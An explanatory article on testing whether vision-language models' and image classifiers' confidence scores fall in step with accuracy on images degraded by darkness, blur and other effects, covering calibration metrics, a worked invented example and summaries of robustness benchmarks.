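# Testing AI confidence scores with images altered to cost known amounts of accuracy

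## What the test asks of a confidence score

A vision-language model (VLM) takes an image and text as input and answers in text. Suppose someone shows a VLM a well-lit photograph of a plate of food and asks which of four named dishes it is, then repeats the question with a dim copy and with a copy so dark that the plate is barely visible. The model will usually give an answer all three times. Each answer can carry a confidence score, a number meant to show how likely the answer is to be correct. The score should be high for the clear photograph, since the answer is probably right. It should be somewhat lower for the dim copy and fall to about 25% for the nearly black one. That is the chance level, the accuracy of random guessing among four options.

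A confidence score should fall as far as accuracy does, and that drop can be measured. In *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, Ferdous (2026) tested Qwen2-VL-2B, a small vision-language model that anyone can download, on four-option questions about 100 food photographs. The model got 99 right on the original photographs, 92 with brightness cut to 30% and some noise added, and 22 with brightness cut to 15%, which is no better than guessing. A well-calibrated score would average roughly 0.99, 0.92 and 0.22 across the three sets.

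A graded test applies an image effect (darkness, blur, fog) at ordered levels and compares the change in confidence with the change in accuracy. The levels should be measured by accuracy impact, the percentage points of accuracy a given model loses to the effect. This may not match the effect's severity, the strength set in the software. The idea predates VLMs. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) applied it to image classifiers, models that pick one label from a fixed list. They hoped that as the images got worse and accuracy dropped, the model's uncertainty would rise to match.

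People want such a score because a system can use it to decide what to do with an answer. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the example of a network that diagnoses disease and passes control to a doctor when its confidence is low. Seifi, Dorovatas and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal LLMs*, write that a VLM with low confidence can abstain, defer to a person, trigger a check or send the question to a stronger model. In practice, the system answers if the score is above a threshold and takes one of these other actions if it is below.

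A threshold is judged by its coverage, which is the share of questions the system answers, and its risk, which is the share of those answers that are wrong. If the model's accuracy is *a* and the user tolerates an error rate of *r*, a system with a perfect confidence score would give every right answer plus as many wrong ones as the user tolerates, for a maximum coverage of *a*/(1 − *r*). Across the twelve VLMs that Seifi and colleagues tested, accuracy on short-answer questions averaged 62%, so the maximum coverage at a tolerated error rate of 20% was 78%. The best score they tried reached 51%. People would have to answer the questions in that gap because the score ranked some wrong answers above right ones.

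A score can also be very high and still be useless for this purpose. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 55.6% of 2,000 questions about everyday photographs correctly, with an average confidence of 0.999. Every answer scored at least 0.9, so a threshold of 0.9 would have accepted them all.

### Where the number comes from

The simplest way to get a confidence score is to ask the model for one. In *Know What You do Not Know*, Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro (2025) ended each question about an image by asking the model to rate its confidence between 0 and 100% and write the rating in brackets after the answer. This rating is called stated confidence, or verbalized confidence. It requires only the model's text, so it works with commercial models whose inner workings outsiders can't see. But because the model generates the rating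 as text, the rating can be missing or malformed, and the model can fall into giving the same value habitually.

Internal confidence comes from the probabilities that the model assigns to its own words. A VLM writes its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. Ferdous took the probability of each token that the model actually wrote and averaged them:

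$$c_{\text{internal}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

Here *T* is the number of tokens in the answer, *y_t* is the token at step *t*, *y_{<t}* are the tokens before it, and *x* is the image together with the question. An answer of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.7 gets 0.8. The score takes almost no extra computation, since the model computes these probabilities anyway, but it requires access to them. It also doesn't directly measure whether the answer is true. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* that a token's probability mainly reflects how well the word fits the words before it, and the words in a false sentence can fit well.

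Other internal scores use the same probabilities differently. One is the probability the model gives to "true" when it is shown its own answer and asked whether that answer is true or false. Another is entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Higher entropy means more uncertainty, so entropy should rise as accuracy falls.

A third source is repetition. Ask the same question several times, with some randomness in how the model picks its words, and see how often it gives the same answer. Xiong and colleagues write this as

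$$c_{\text{sampling}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}\{\hat{Y}_i = \tilde{Y}\}$$

where *Ỹ* is the answer under examination, *Ŷ_i* is the *i*-th of *M* repeated answers, and the bold 1 counts one when the two agree and zero when they don't. Seven agreements out of ten give 0.7. This works on closed models too, but it is expensive: Seifi and colleagues count eleven runs of the model for a score based on ten samples, against one for stated confidence. With free-form answers someone also has to decide when two differently worded replies agree. And with multiple choice the method may have little to work on, because a model often gives the same short reply every time. Ten samples from the models in that study yielded between 1.4 and 2.3 distinct answers on average, depending on the question set.

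### Accuracy, ECE, Brier score and AUROC

Take *n* answers. Let *c_i* be the confidence score of answer *i*, between 0 and 1, and let *y_i* be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Accuracy is then the average of the *y_i*, and mean confidence is the average of the *c_i*:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i \qquad\qquad \text{mean confidence} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i$$

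Calibration is agreement between the two among answers with the same score. Of 100 answers given at 0.8, Guo and colleagues expect 80 to be right. Since few answers share exactly the same score, they sort answers into *M* bins of equal width, so that with ten bins one bin holds scores above 0.7 and up to 0.8, the next holds scores above 0.8 and up to 0.9, and so on. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between accuracy and mean confidence over the bins, weighted by how many answers each bin *B_m* holds:

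$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}(B_m) - \text{confidence}(B_m)\bigr|$$

A score that gives every answer the model's overall accuracy has an ECE of 0, the ideal value, but Ovadia and colleagues warn that such predictions are perfectly calibrated and uninformative. When a score never changes, its ECE depends only on the model's accuracy. On images from COCO, another common collection, Qwen2.5-VL-7B again put all 2,000 answers in the top bin, but 91.1% of them were right, and ECE was 0.087. On the questions where 55.6% were right, the gap between 0.999 and 0.556 is about 0.44. ECE was lower on COCO because the model was more accurate there, with no improvement in the score itself.

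The Brier score averages the squared distance between confidence and outcome:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (c_i - y_i)^2$$

For classifiers, researchers often compute the Brier score over the probabilities of all the labels, but the version here uses a single confidence score per answer. Lower is better, and it reaches zero only if every right answer has a confidence of 1 and every wrong answer has a confidence of 0. This makes it harder to get a good result by giving every answer the same confidence. Seifi and colleagues used a small set of marked answers to convert each method's scores into probabilities. Afterwards, all the methods had an ECE of 0.11 to 0.13, the same as a constant guess, but their Brier scores still differed.

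AUROC ignores the size of the numbers and looks only at their order. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, explain it as a probability: draw one right answer and one wrong answer at random, and AUROC is the chance that the right one has the higher score. With *n*₊ right answers and *n*₋ wrong ones,

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_+\,n_-}\sum_{i\,\text{right}}\;\sum_{j\,\text{wrong}} \Bigl[\mathbf{1}\{c_i > c_j\} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}\{c_i = c_j\}\Bigr]$$

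so that a tie counts half. Random scores get 0.5, perfect separation gets 1, and a value under 0.5 means that wrong answers tend to score higher. Halving every score leaves AUROC exactly where it was. It therefore cannot reveal that a model is overconfident, which is the thing that ECE is good at revealing.

### The steps of the test

1. Choose images and questions with known answers, and put the questions to the model. Accuracy and mean confidence on these unaltered images form the clean baseline.
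2. Make altered copies of the same images at ordered levels, and leave the questions and answer options as they were.
3. Ask every question again for every copy. Record the answer, whether it is right, and its confidence score.
4. Compute accuracy and mean confidence for each level separately.
5. Subtract each level's figures from the baseline, and set the fall in confidence beside the fall in accuracy.

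Using the same images throughout keeps the difficulty of the questions fixed, so a fall in accuracy can be attributed to the effect. However, the number of answers grows quickly as effects and levels are added. Ferdous used six effects at three levels each, plus a clean baseline, for a total of 19 conditions and 1,900 answers per model. Borszukovszki and colleagues used three effects at five levels each, which made 16 versions of every image including the original, and checked the answers by hand.

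Models sometimes decline to answer when an image is badly distorted, which may be the right response. The researchers counted these replies as neither right nor wrong and recorded no confidence for them. That is a fair choice, but accuracy at the worst distortion levels then covers only the images the model answered, so readers need to see the refusal rate next to it.

Sample size limits how closely spaced the levels of accuracy loss can be. With 100 photographs per condition, Ferdous gives a 95% interval of 14% to 30% for the 22% accuracy, far below the clean interval, which starts at 97%. The interval for the 92% accuracy runs from 86% to 97%, so a loss of seven points is about the smallest that a set of this size can show clearly. A smaller loss might be due to chance, so a confidence score that didn't fall with it would not clearly have failed the test.

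### Two demands on one score

The comparison in the last step tests whether mean confidence follows accuracy from one level to the next. A score can pass this test and still not help in deciding which answers at a given level to trust. When all the photographs are about equally dark, a threshold is useful only if the score helps with that decision, so right answers should also score higher than wrong ones within each level.

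Xiong and colleagues make a similar distinction for language models. They treat calibration and failure prediction (telling right answers from wrong) as separate tasks, and measure them with ECE and AUROC respectively. In a graded test, both have to be computed separately at each level. A constant score equal to overall accuracy has an ECE of 0 when all levels are pooled, even though it does not change as the images get darker. Its error appears only when ECE is computed for each level. AUROC is hard to use at the easy levels because it compares right answers with wrong ones, and there may be few or no wrong ones. If the model gets 99 of 100 clean photographs right, all 99 pairs contain the same wrong answer, so the result depends on that one photograph. If it gets all 100 right, there are no pairs and AUROC is undefined.

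### Scores A and B

An invented example shows how different the two demands can be. A model answers one question about each of 100 clear photographs, 100 dim copies and 100 very dark copies, and gets 90, 70 and 40 right. Score A gives every answer the model's accuracy at that brightness level, which is 0.9 for the clear photographs, 0.7 for the dim copies and 0.4 for the very dark ones. Score B gives 0.9 to every right answer and 0.8 to every wrong one.

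| | Clear | Dim | Very dark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right / wrong answers | 90 / 10 | 70 / 30 | 40 / 60 |
| Accuracy | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Score A, mean confidence | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Score A, ECE | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Score A, AUROC | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Score B, mean confidence | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Score B, ECE | 0.17 | 0.31 | 0.52 |
| Score B, AUROC | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Score A's mean matches accuracy at every level by construction, so its ECE is 0. Within a level all its values are equal, every pair is a tie, and AUROC is 0.5. Pool the three levels, though, and the picture changes. There are now 200 right answers and 100 wrong ones, which makes 20,000 pairs. The 90 right answers on clear photographs outscore the 30 + 60 wrong answers on darker ones, for 8,100 wins. The 70 right answers on dim photographs outscore the 60 wrong answers on very dark ones, for 4,200 more. Ties within levels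 number 90 × 10 + 70 × 30 + 40 × 60 = 5,400 and count half. So

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}} = \frac{8{,}100 + 4{,}200 + \tfrac{1}{2}\times 5{,}400}{20{,}000} = \frac{15{,}000}{20{,}000} = 0.75$$

A light meter and a table of past accuracies could produce this score without ever seeing an answer.

For Score B the mean on clear photographs is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.89. On dim ones it is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.87, and on very dark ones 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.84. Accuracy has dropped by 50 points and confidence by 5. Over all 300 answers, the 200 right ones sit 0.1 below their true accuracy of 1 and the 100 wrong ones sit 0.8 above their true accuracy of 0, so

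$$\text{ECE} = \tfrac{200}{300}\times 0.1 + \tfrac{100}{300}\times 0.8 \approx 0.33$$

Score B fails the graded test even though it is higher for every right answer than for any wrong one, which makes its AUROC 1 at each level and over all levels combined. Score A passes the test but can't be used to tell right answers from wrong ones within any level.

That verdict on Score B assumes that confidence should fall by about as much as accuracy does. Score B's mean equals 0.8 plus a tenth of the accuracy, so it falls at every level, and its correlation with accuracy across the three levels is 1. It would therefore pass a test that checked only the direction of change or the correlation. The ECE of 0.33 also depends on the number of bins. It was calculated with ten, which put scores of 0.8 and 0.9 in separate bins. With four, the number Borszukovszki and colleagues used for their calibration plots,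 both scores fall in the top bin, where mean confidence is 0.87 and accuracy is 0.67, so ECE drops to 0.20.

The Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.18 for Score A, the light meter, and 0.22 for Score B. Ovadia and colleagues explain such differences by breaking the Brier score into uncertainty minus resolution plus reliability. Uncertainty depends only on overall accuracy, so it is ⅔ × ⅓ = 0.222 for both scores. Resolution measures how far the score sorts answers into groups of different accuracy, and reliability, despite its name, measures miscalibration. Score A comes to 0.222 − 0.042 + 0 = 0.180, and Score B to 0.222 − 0.222 + 0.220 = 0.220. Score B sorts the answers perfectly, but its miscalibration cancels nearly all the benefit. Giving every answer a confidence of 0.67 would have scored 0.222, barely worse than Score B.

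Score B becomes the better choice when the system answers only above a confidence threshold. If the user tolerates a 20% error rate, with Score A the system can answer everything on the clear and dim photographs, which gives 200 answers, 40 of them wrong. With Score B it can also give 200 answers, all of them correct. If the user tolerates only a 5% error rate, the system can give no answers with Score A but can still give all 200 with Score B.

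Pooled AUROC hides this difference because it mixes two kinds of comparison. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026), which concerns language models' attempts at reasoning problems, separates them:

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}} = \lambda\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{within}} + (1-\lambda)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{between}}$$

where λ is the share of right–wrong pairs that come from the same group. If the groups are the three levels, λ for Score A is 5,400/20,000, or 0.27. The within-level part is 0.5 and the between-level part is 12,300/14,600, about 0.84, which together give back the 0.75. More levels make λ smaller: with 19 conditions of equal size and equal accuracy, only one pair in nineteen would come from within a condition.

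*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) includes a predictor close to Score A, tested on real data. It is given the difficulty of each task but no information about the attempt it is judging. Its pooled AUROC was 0.945, but its AUROC within a task was exactly 0.5. Milder cases are easier to miss. In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026), one measure of a language model's certainty had a pooled AUROC of 0.799 but only 0.583 within a question, because on average 99% of the pooled pairs came from different questions. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) reports that pooling can even reverse the order of two methods, and therefore does not use pooled AUROC as its headline result.

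Score B's fault is easier to correct than Score A's. With a few marked answers, a user could replace Score B's 0.9 with 1 and its 0.8 with 0. Its means would then be 0.90, 0.70 and 0.40, and it would meet both demands. Real scores never separate right answers from wrong ones so cleanly, but they can be corrected in the same way to the extent that they rank right answers above wrong ones. Score A can't be corrected this way because it gives every answer at a given level the same score. Whatever number replaces 0.7, the 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones on the dim photographs will still share it.

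## Image classifiers: where the method began

Graded tests need a standard set of images altered by increasing amounts. Researchers on image classifiers share one called ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They started with the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, and applied 15 effects at five levels of severity each. This produced 75 altered versions of each photograph.

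| Group | Effects |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise, shot noise, impulse noise |
| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation, JPEG compression |

Some effects vary at random even at a fixed level, so the fog, for example, differs from one photograph to the next. Four more effects, one per group, are meant for tuning a method before the real test. Including them brings the totals to 19 effects and 95 altered versions. Hendrycks and Dietterich also made a smaller edition called CIFAR-10-C from CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes.

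The five levels are settings in the software that draws each effect. They run from barely noticeable to destructive, but nothing in the design makes level 3 fog cost as much accuracy as level 3 blur. Hendrycks and Dietterich knew that some effects were harder than others, and they adjusted for it by dividing each network's errors by those of AlexNet, an older classifier. One of their two measures uses the errors as they stand. The other first subtracts the errors that each network makes on clean images:

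$$\text{Relative CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\bigl(E_{s,c} - E_{\text{clean}}\bigr)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\bigl(E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c} - E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{\text{clean}}\bigr)}$$

Here *E_{s,c}* is the error rate under effect *c* at severity *s*, so each bracket is an accuracy impact. ResNet-50, a much stronger network than AlexNet, got 23.9% of the clean images wrong against AlexNet's 43.5%. Averaged over the 15 effects, it scored 76.7% on the first measure and 105.0% on the second, meaning that it made fewer errors than AlexNet on the altered images but lost slightly more accuracy to the effects. It made 57% as many errors as AlexNet under changes in brightness, but 89% as many behind simulated frosted glass. The accuracy impact of a severity level therefore depends on the network and has to be measured for each one, and the same is true of VLMs.

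### Calibration on worsening images

A few months later, Ovadia and colleagues used these images to test whether a classifier that is well calibrated on clean images stays well calibrated as image quality falls. A classifier gives every label on its list a probability, and its confidence is the highest of these. The researchers compared seven ways of producing the probabilities.

The baseline uses the network's probabilities unchanged. Temperature scaling corrects them afterwards, using clean images held back from training. Dropout runs each image through the network many times with random parts switched off and averages the results. An ensemble averages the predictions of ten networks trained separately from different random starting points. Stochastic variational inference (SVI) replaces the network's fixed weights with probability distributions and samples from them. The remaining two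 methods apply dropout or SVI to the last layer only, which takes much less computation.

The researchers applied 16 effects at five severities to the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets, making 80 altered versions of each. They also rotated and shifted handwritten digits from MNIST by increasing amounts, and ran similar tests on newsgroup posts, advertising clicks and bacterial DNA.

On the photographs, accuracy and calibration both got worse as severity rose. The methods all had fairly low ECE at low severity, and differences between them appeared at higher levels. The table gives the median and 75th percentile of ECE over all the altered versions of each set.

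| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, 75th percentile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Ensemble | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |
| SVI | 0.064 | 0.187 | – | – |
| Last-layer dropout | 0.136 | 0.292 | 0.071 | 0.123 |
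| Last-layer SVI | 0.135 | 0.275 | 0.106 | 0.148 |

SVI has no ImageNet figures because it proved hard to get working on a set of that size.

Temperature scaling is the instructive case, because it is designed to fix calibration and does so on clean images. A network computes a raw score *z_k* for each label *k* and turns the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every raw score by one number, *T*, before that step:

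$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A *T* above 1 brings the probabilities closer together, which lowers confidence. The top label stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change. The user picks the *T* that works best on clean images and then keeps it.

A temperature *T* that works on clean images can leave a classifier overconfident on altered ones. Suppose the raw scores of a two-label classifier always differ by 4 on clean images, which gives a confidence of 0.98, while accuracy is 0.88. Setting *T* to 2 halves the difference and lowers confidence to 0.88, matching accuracy. Now suppose blurring the images shrinks the difference to 3 and lowers accuracy to 0.65. Confidence would be 0.95 without correction and 0.82 with *T* at 2, which is still 17 points too high. Matching the accuracy would take a *T* of nearly 5, and nobody can find that value without labelled blurred images. On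 the study's photographs, temperature scaling likewise beat the baseline, but its ECE rose considerably with severity. On the advertising data, temperature scaling made calibration worse, with a median ECE of 0.113 compared with 0.097 without it.

Ensembles performed best on the altered photographs. Ten networks that agree about a clear image may disagree about a blurred one, and averaging their scores then lowers confidence. If one network gives "cat" 0.9, another gives "dog" 0.9, and each gives the other animal 0.1, the average is 0.5 for each animal. To check that the benefit didn't come from size alone, Ovadia and colleagues trained single networks with twice as many filters, and these were no more accurate or better calibrated at medium and high severity. Five networks gave most of the improvement. An ensemble of ten needs about ten times the computation and storage of one network.

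The ranking varied by dataset. SVI did best on the handwritten digits under heavy shifts, despite having the lowest accuracy on the unaltered ones. On the advertising data, dropout overtook ensembles in Brier score once the researchers had scrambled more than 60% of the category values. Better calibration on clean data did not usually mean better calibration on altered data, and every method's calibration worsened as the alterations grew. Even the ensemble had an ECE above 0.11 on a quarter of the altered CIFAR-10 sets.

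### Estimating accuracy without labels

A score that passed the graded test would also let someone estimate a model's accuracy on a set of new, unlabeled images from its confidence. In *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025) compared twelve measures that might do this, several of them based on confidence alone.

Average confidence is the simplest. It takes the mean confidence on the new images as the estimate of accuracy. A variant called difference of confidence starts from the known accuracy on clean images and subtracts the fall in confidence:

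$$\widehat{\text{accuracy}}_{\text{new}} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{clean}} - \bigl(\text{confidence}_{\text{clean}} - \text{confidence}_{\text{new}}\bigr)$$

This is the comparison from the graded test, rearranged. It gives the right answer exactly when confidence has fallen as far as accuracy.

Average thresholded confidence (ATC) counts answers instead. The user finds a threshold *t* on labelled clean images such that the share of answers above it equals the accuracy, and then applies the same threshold to the *m* new images:

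$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\{c_i^{\text{clean}} > t\} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{clean}} \qquad\qquad \widehat{\text{accuracy}}_{\text{new}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}\{c_j^{\text{new}} > t\}$$

The two approaches can give very different estimates from the same score. Score B, the invented score, gave 0.9 to every right answer and 0.8 to every wrong one. Accuracy on the very dark photographs was 0.40, but with Score B, average confidence would estimate 0.84 and difference of confidence 0.85. ATC would give the correct estimate, because a threshold of 0.85 has 90% of the clear photographs above it, which matches their accuracy, and 40% of the very dark ones. With Score A, which gave every answer the accuracy at its brightness level, average confidence is exact and ATC fails. All the clear photographs score 0.9, so no threshold can have 90% of them above it, and a threshold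 just below 0.9 would give an accuracy estimate of zero for the darker photographs. ATC needs the share of answers below the threshold to match the share that are wrong, which can happen even when the score is badly calibrated.

Deng and colleagues tested five classifiers on the 95 altered versions of ImageNet and on a second collection, here called ImageNet-3D, which has six effects at five levels each. These effects use the scene's depth and geometry, so fog, for example, can thicken with distance. For each classifier, they computed *R*², the share of the variation in accuracy across altered sets that a straight-line fit on the measure accounts for.

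| Measure | ImageNet-C, four classifiers | ImageNet-C, ConvNeXt | ImageNet-3D, all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 0.957 | 0.543 | 0.956 |
| ATC | 0.972 | 0.409 | 0.985 |
| Class transport distance | 0.934 | 0.918 | 0.875 |
| Nuclear norm | 0.985 | 0.967 | 0.975 |

Confidence followed accuracy closely for four of the classifiers, but much less closely for ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, on ImageNet-C. On ImageNet-3D, the relationship was strong for ConvNeXt too (0.969 for average confidence and 0.982 for ATC). Good results with one set of effects are therefore weak evidence about another set, even for the same model.

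The lower two measures draw on dispersity, which is how evenly a model's predictions spread over the classes. A classifier faced with bad images may push most of them into a few classes while remaining confident about each. Class transport distance looks only at this spread. The nuclear norm combines it with confidence. It treats the predictions as a matrix *P*, with a row for each of *n* images and a column for each of *k* classes, and adds up the matrix's singular values:

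$$\frac{\lVert P\rVert_*}{\sqrt{\min(n,k)\cdot n}}$$

When a classifier is certain about every image, the result is 1 if its answers are spread evenly over 1,000 classes, with at least one image per class, and about 0.03 if they all fall in the same class. Average confidence is 1 in both cases. Deng and colleagues also computed rank correlations, which reflect only whether a measure puts the altered sets in the right order. Measures that combine confidence with dispersity also did best on these.

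Dispersity can also mislead, because an uneven spread of answers may be correct. When the researchers made some classes much rarer than others, the two measures based on dispersity alone tracked accuracy poorly, and the combined measures became unreliable once the rarest class had less than 40% as many images as the most common. Average confidence tracked accuracy throughout. Because dispersity describes a whole set of answers, it also can't be used to judge whether a particular one is trustworthy.

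A high *R*², like a high correlation, is not enough to pass the graded test. Score B would have an *R*² of 1 and still fail. Fitting a straight line can turn a score like this into a good estimate of accuracy, but the fit requires altered images with labels.

### CIFAR-10-C in 2026

Researchers still use the 2019 image sets. In *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026) trained many versions of three kinds of classifier on CIFAR-10 to find out which measurements, taken before testing on any altered images, predict how much accuracy a version will lose on CIFAR-10-C. One of these measurements was calibration error on the training images. Measurements that predicted performance well on clean test images did not reliably predict it on altered ones, which extends the earlier finding about calibration to a much wider range of measurements.

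A second 2026 study tested a different kind of uncertainty score on all 75 conditions of CIFAR-10-C. Chau, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prediction-Set Size*, worked with conformal prediction, a method that returns a set of plausible labels in place of a single one. It first measures how badly the true label fits on each of *n* calibration images. In their main version, the misfit *s* is 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave the label. Each candidate label *y* for a new image *x* then gets a p-value:

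$$\pi_x(y) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \ge s(x,y)\}}{n+1}$$

With 5,000 calibration images, if 249 of the true labels fit as badly as a candidate label or worse, the candidate's p-value is 250/5,001, or about 0.05. The set contains every label whose p-value is above a chosen error level. If the new images come from the same source as the calibration images, the set will miss the true label at a rate no higher than that level. As with temperature scaling, the calibration images here were clean, so the guarantee does not cover corrupted images.

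The number of labels in the set can serve as a coarse uncertainty score. Chau and colleagues proposed scores that use all the p-values and reported an AUROC for each. This AUROC is the chance that a corrupted image has higher uncertainty than a clean one, rather than the chance that a wrong answer has higher uncertainty than a right one. Averaged over the 75 conditions, their best score reached 68.9%. One minus the classifier's highest probability reached 68.6%, so the more elaborate scores added little here. Set size at an error level of 10% got exactly 50%, because every set contained one label and so every pair was tied.

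How good 69% is depends on how much each condition reduces accuracy. If a mild blur doesn't change accuracy, confidence shouldn't fall either, and the value should be near 50%. A score that reached 80% there would be reacting to the look of the image. If a severe blur removes most of the accuracy, a value above 80% shows that uncertainty tended to rise, but not that it rose enough, since a drop in confidence from 0.99 to 0.98 could produce the same value.

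Chau and colleagues separately tested how well the highest probability distinguished right answers from wrong ones on clean CIFAR-10 images, and found an AUROC of 91.7%. The 68.6% measures how well it distinguished clean images from corrupted ones. Neither figure shows how well it would distinguish right answers from wrong ones among images that are all equally blurred.

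## Setting the levels by accuracy lost

A graded test compares a fall in confidence with a fall in accuracy, so it requires measuring the fall in accuracy first. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) measures it for 49 image effects. Forty-two have low, mid and high severity levels, and the other seven, such as turning the picture upside down or inverting its colors, are either on or off, for a total of 133 settings (42 × 3 + 7). Many of the effects also appear in ImageNet-C, but Saxena and colleagues chose new strengths for them and added other effects, including watermarks, text printed over the picture and resampling.

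They ran 11 open-weight models from four families on every setting. The main results average the nine models that answer directly. The other two reason at length before answering and are reported separately. All the questions are multiple choice. The 869 from MMBench depend mostly on what is visible in the image, and the nine models got 85% to 91% of them right on clean images. The 532 from MMMU-Pro are professional-level problems with ten options each, and the models got 31% to 42% right.

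### Severity and accuracy impact

Dimming the MMBench pictures to a tenth of their brightness lowered the nine models' accuracy by 1.6 points on average. The mildest setting of glass blur, which scrambles neighboring pixels as frosted glass would, lowered it by 8.1 points. The largest losses came from effects that resample or bend the picture. The strongest upsampling lowered accuracy by 26 to 34 points, depending on the model, and the strongest elastic distortion lowered it by 23 to 29.

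The table gives the MMBench losses for blur, lighting and weather, in percentage points.

| Effect | Models averaged | Low | Mid | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoom blur | three InternVL3.5 | 1.6 | 7.2 | 13.4 |
| Zoom blur | three Qwen3-VL | 0.6 | 4.7 | 10.9 |
| Motion blur | three InternVL3.5 | 0.7 | 3.1 | 7.3 |
| Glass blur | three InternVL3.5 | 9.8 | 8.3 | 7.1 |
| Glass blur | three Qwen3-VL | 7.0 | 5.6 | 4.1 |
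| Darkening | all nine | slight gain | slight gain | 1.6 |
| Fog, frost, snow, rain, spatter | all nine | under 2 | – | under 10.3 |

The weather figures are upper limits. At low severity, no weather effect was among the five most harmful alterations for any model. At high severity, only upsampling, elastic distortion and zoom blur lowered accuracy more on average than turning the picture upside down, which lowered it by 10.3 points.

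The 1.6-point loss for darkening is uncertain. A separate breakdown by model family puts the loss for the Qwen models at 4.0 points, but strong darkening turned only about 3.1% of those models' answers from right to wrong. The loss can't be larger than that share, so at least one of the figures must be wrong.

Glass blur reduces accuracy less at stronger settings. Only the amount of smoothing changes between its levels, and heavier smoothing may hide some of the scrambling, though this hasn't been tested. Saxena and colleagues hypothesize that scrambling and stretching reduce accuracy more than darkening because of how most VLMs process pictures. These models cut a picture into small patches and turn each patch into numbers. Scrambling changes the pattern inside a patch, whereas darkening mostly leaves it intact.

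For each model and effect, they also checked whether the accuracy loss ever shrank as severity rose. It did in 30% of cases on MMBench and 56% on MMMU-Pro. The rank correlation between severity and accuracy loss averaged 0.71 on MMBench and 0.34 on MMMU-Pro.

Saxena and colleagues sort the results into tiers by points of accuracy lost: benign (up to 1), mild (1 to 3), moderate (3 to 10) and catastrophic (over 10). Each row below covers 378 combinations of 42 effects and nine models.

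| MMBench severity | Benign | Mild | Moderate | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 304 | 48 | 24 | 2 |
| Mid | 182 | 127 | 60 | 9 |
| High | 94 | 113 | 133 | 38 |

The benign column includes cases where accuracy rose. Sui, Li and colleagues (2025) also found such increases with mild effects in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*.

A quarter of the high-severity combinations lowered accuracy by at most one point. A confidence score that barely moved on those images would be right, but a tester who assumed high severity meant a large loss of accuracy would mark it as a failure. A tester who used low-severity glass blur as the easy level, expecting confidence to hold steady, would also mark down a score that correctly fell by eight points.

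### What the image was worth

The tiers treat a ten-point loss the same everywhere, but a model that gets 31% on ten-option questions has only about 21 points above guessing to lose. Saxena and colleagues therefore also measured how much the image helps in the first place. They put the questions to each model with the image removed and computed

$$\Delta = \text{Acc}_{\text{clean}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{altered}} \qquad \text{VG} = \text{Acc}_{\text{clean}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{no image}} \qquad \text{RCE} = \frac{\Delta}{\text{VG}} \times 100\%$$

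Here Δ is the accuracy drop, VG is the visual gain and RCE is the relative corruption error. InternVL3.5-4B scored 86.3% on MMBench with clean images and 41.4% with no images, a visual gain of 44.9 points. Strong upsampling lowered its accuracy by 30.5 points, or 68% of what the model gained from having the images (30.5/44.9).

Visual gain averaged 46.7 points on MMBench and 11.9 on MMMU-Pro, where the models get much of their accuracy from the text alone. A small loss of accuracy on MMMU-Pro can therefore be a large share of the visual gain. Zoom blur at high severity had an average RCE of 78% on MMMU-Pro and 25% on MMBench.

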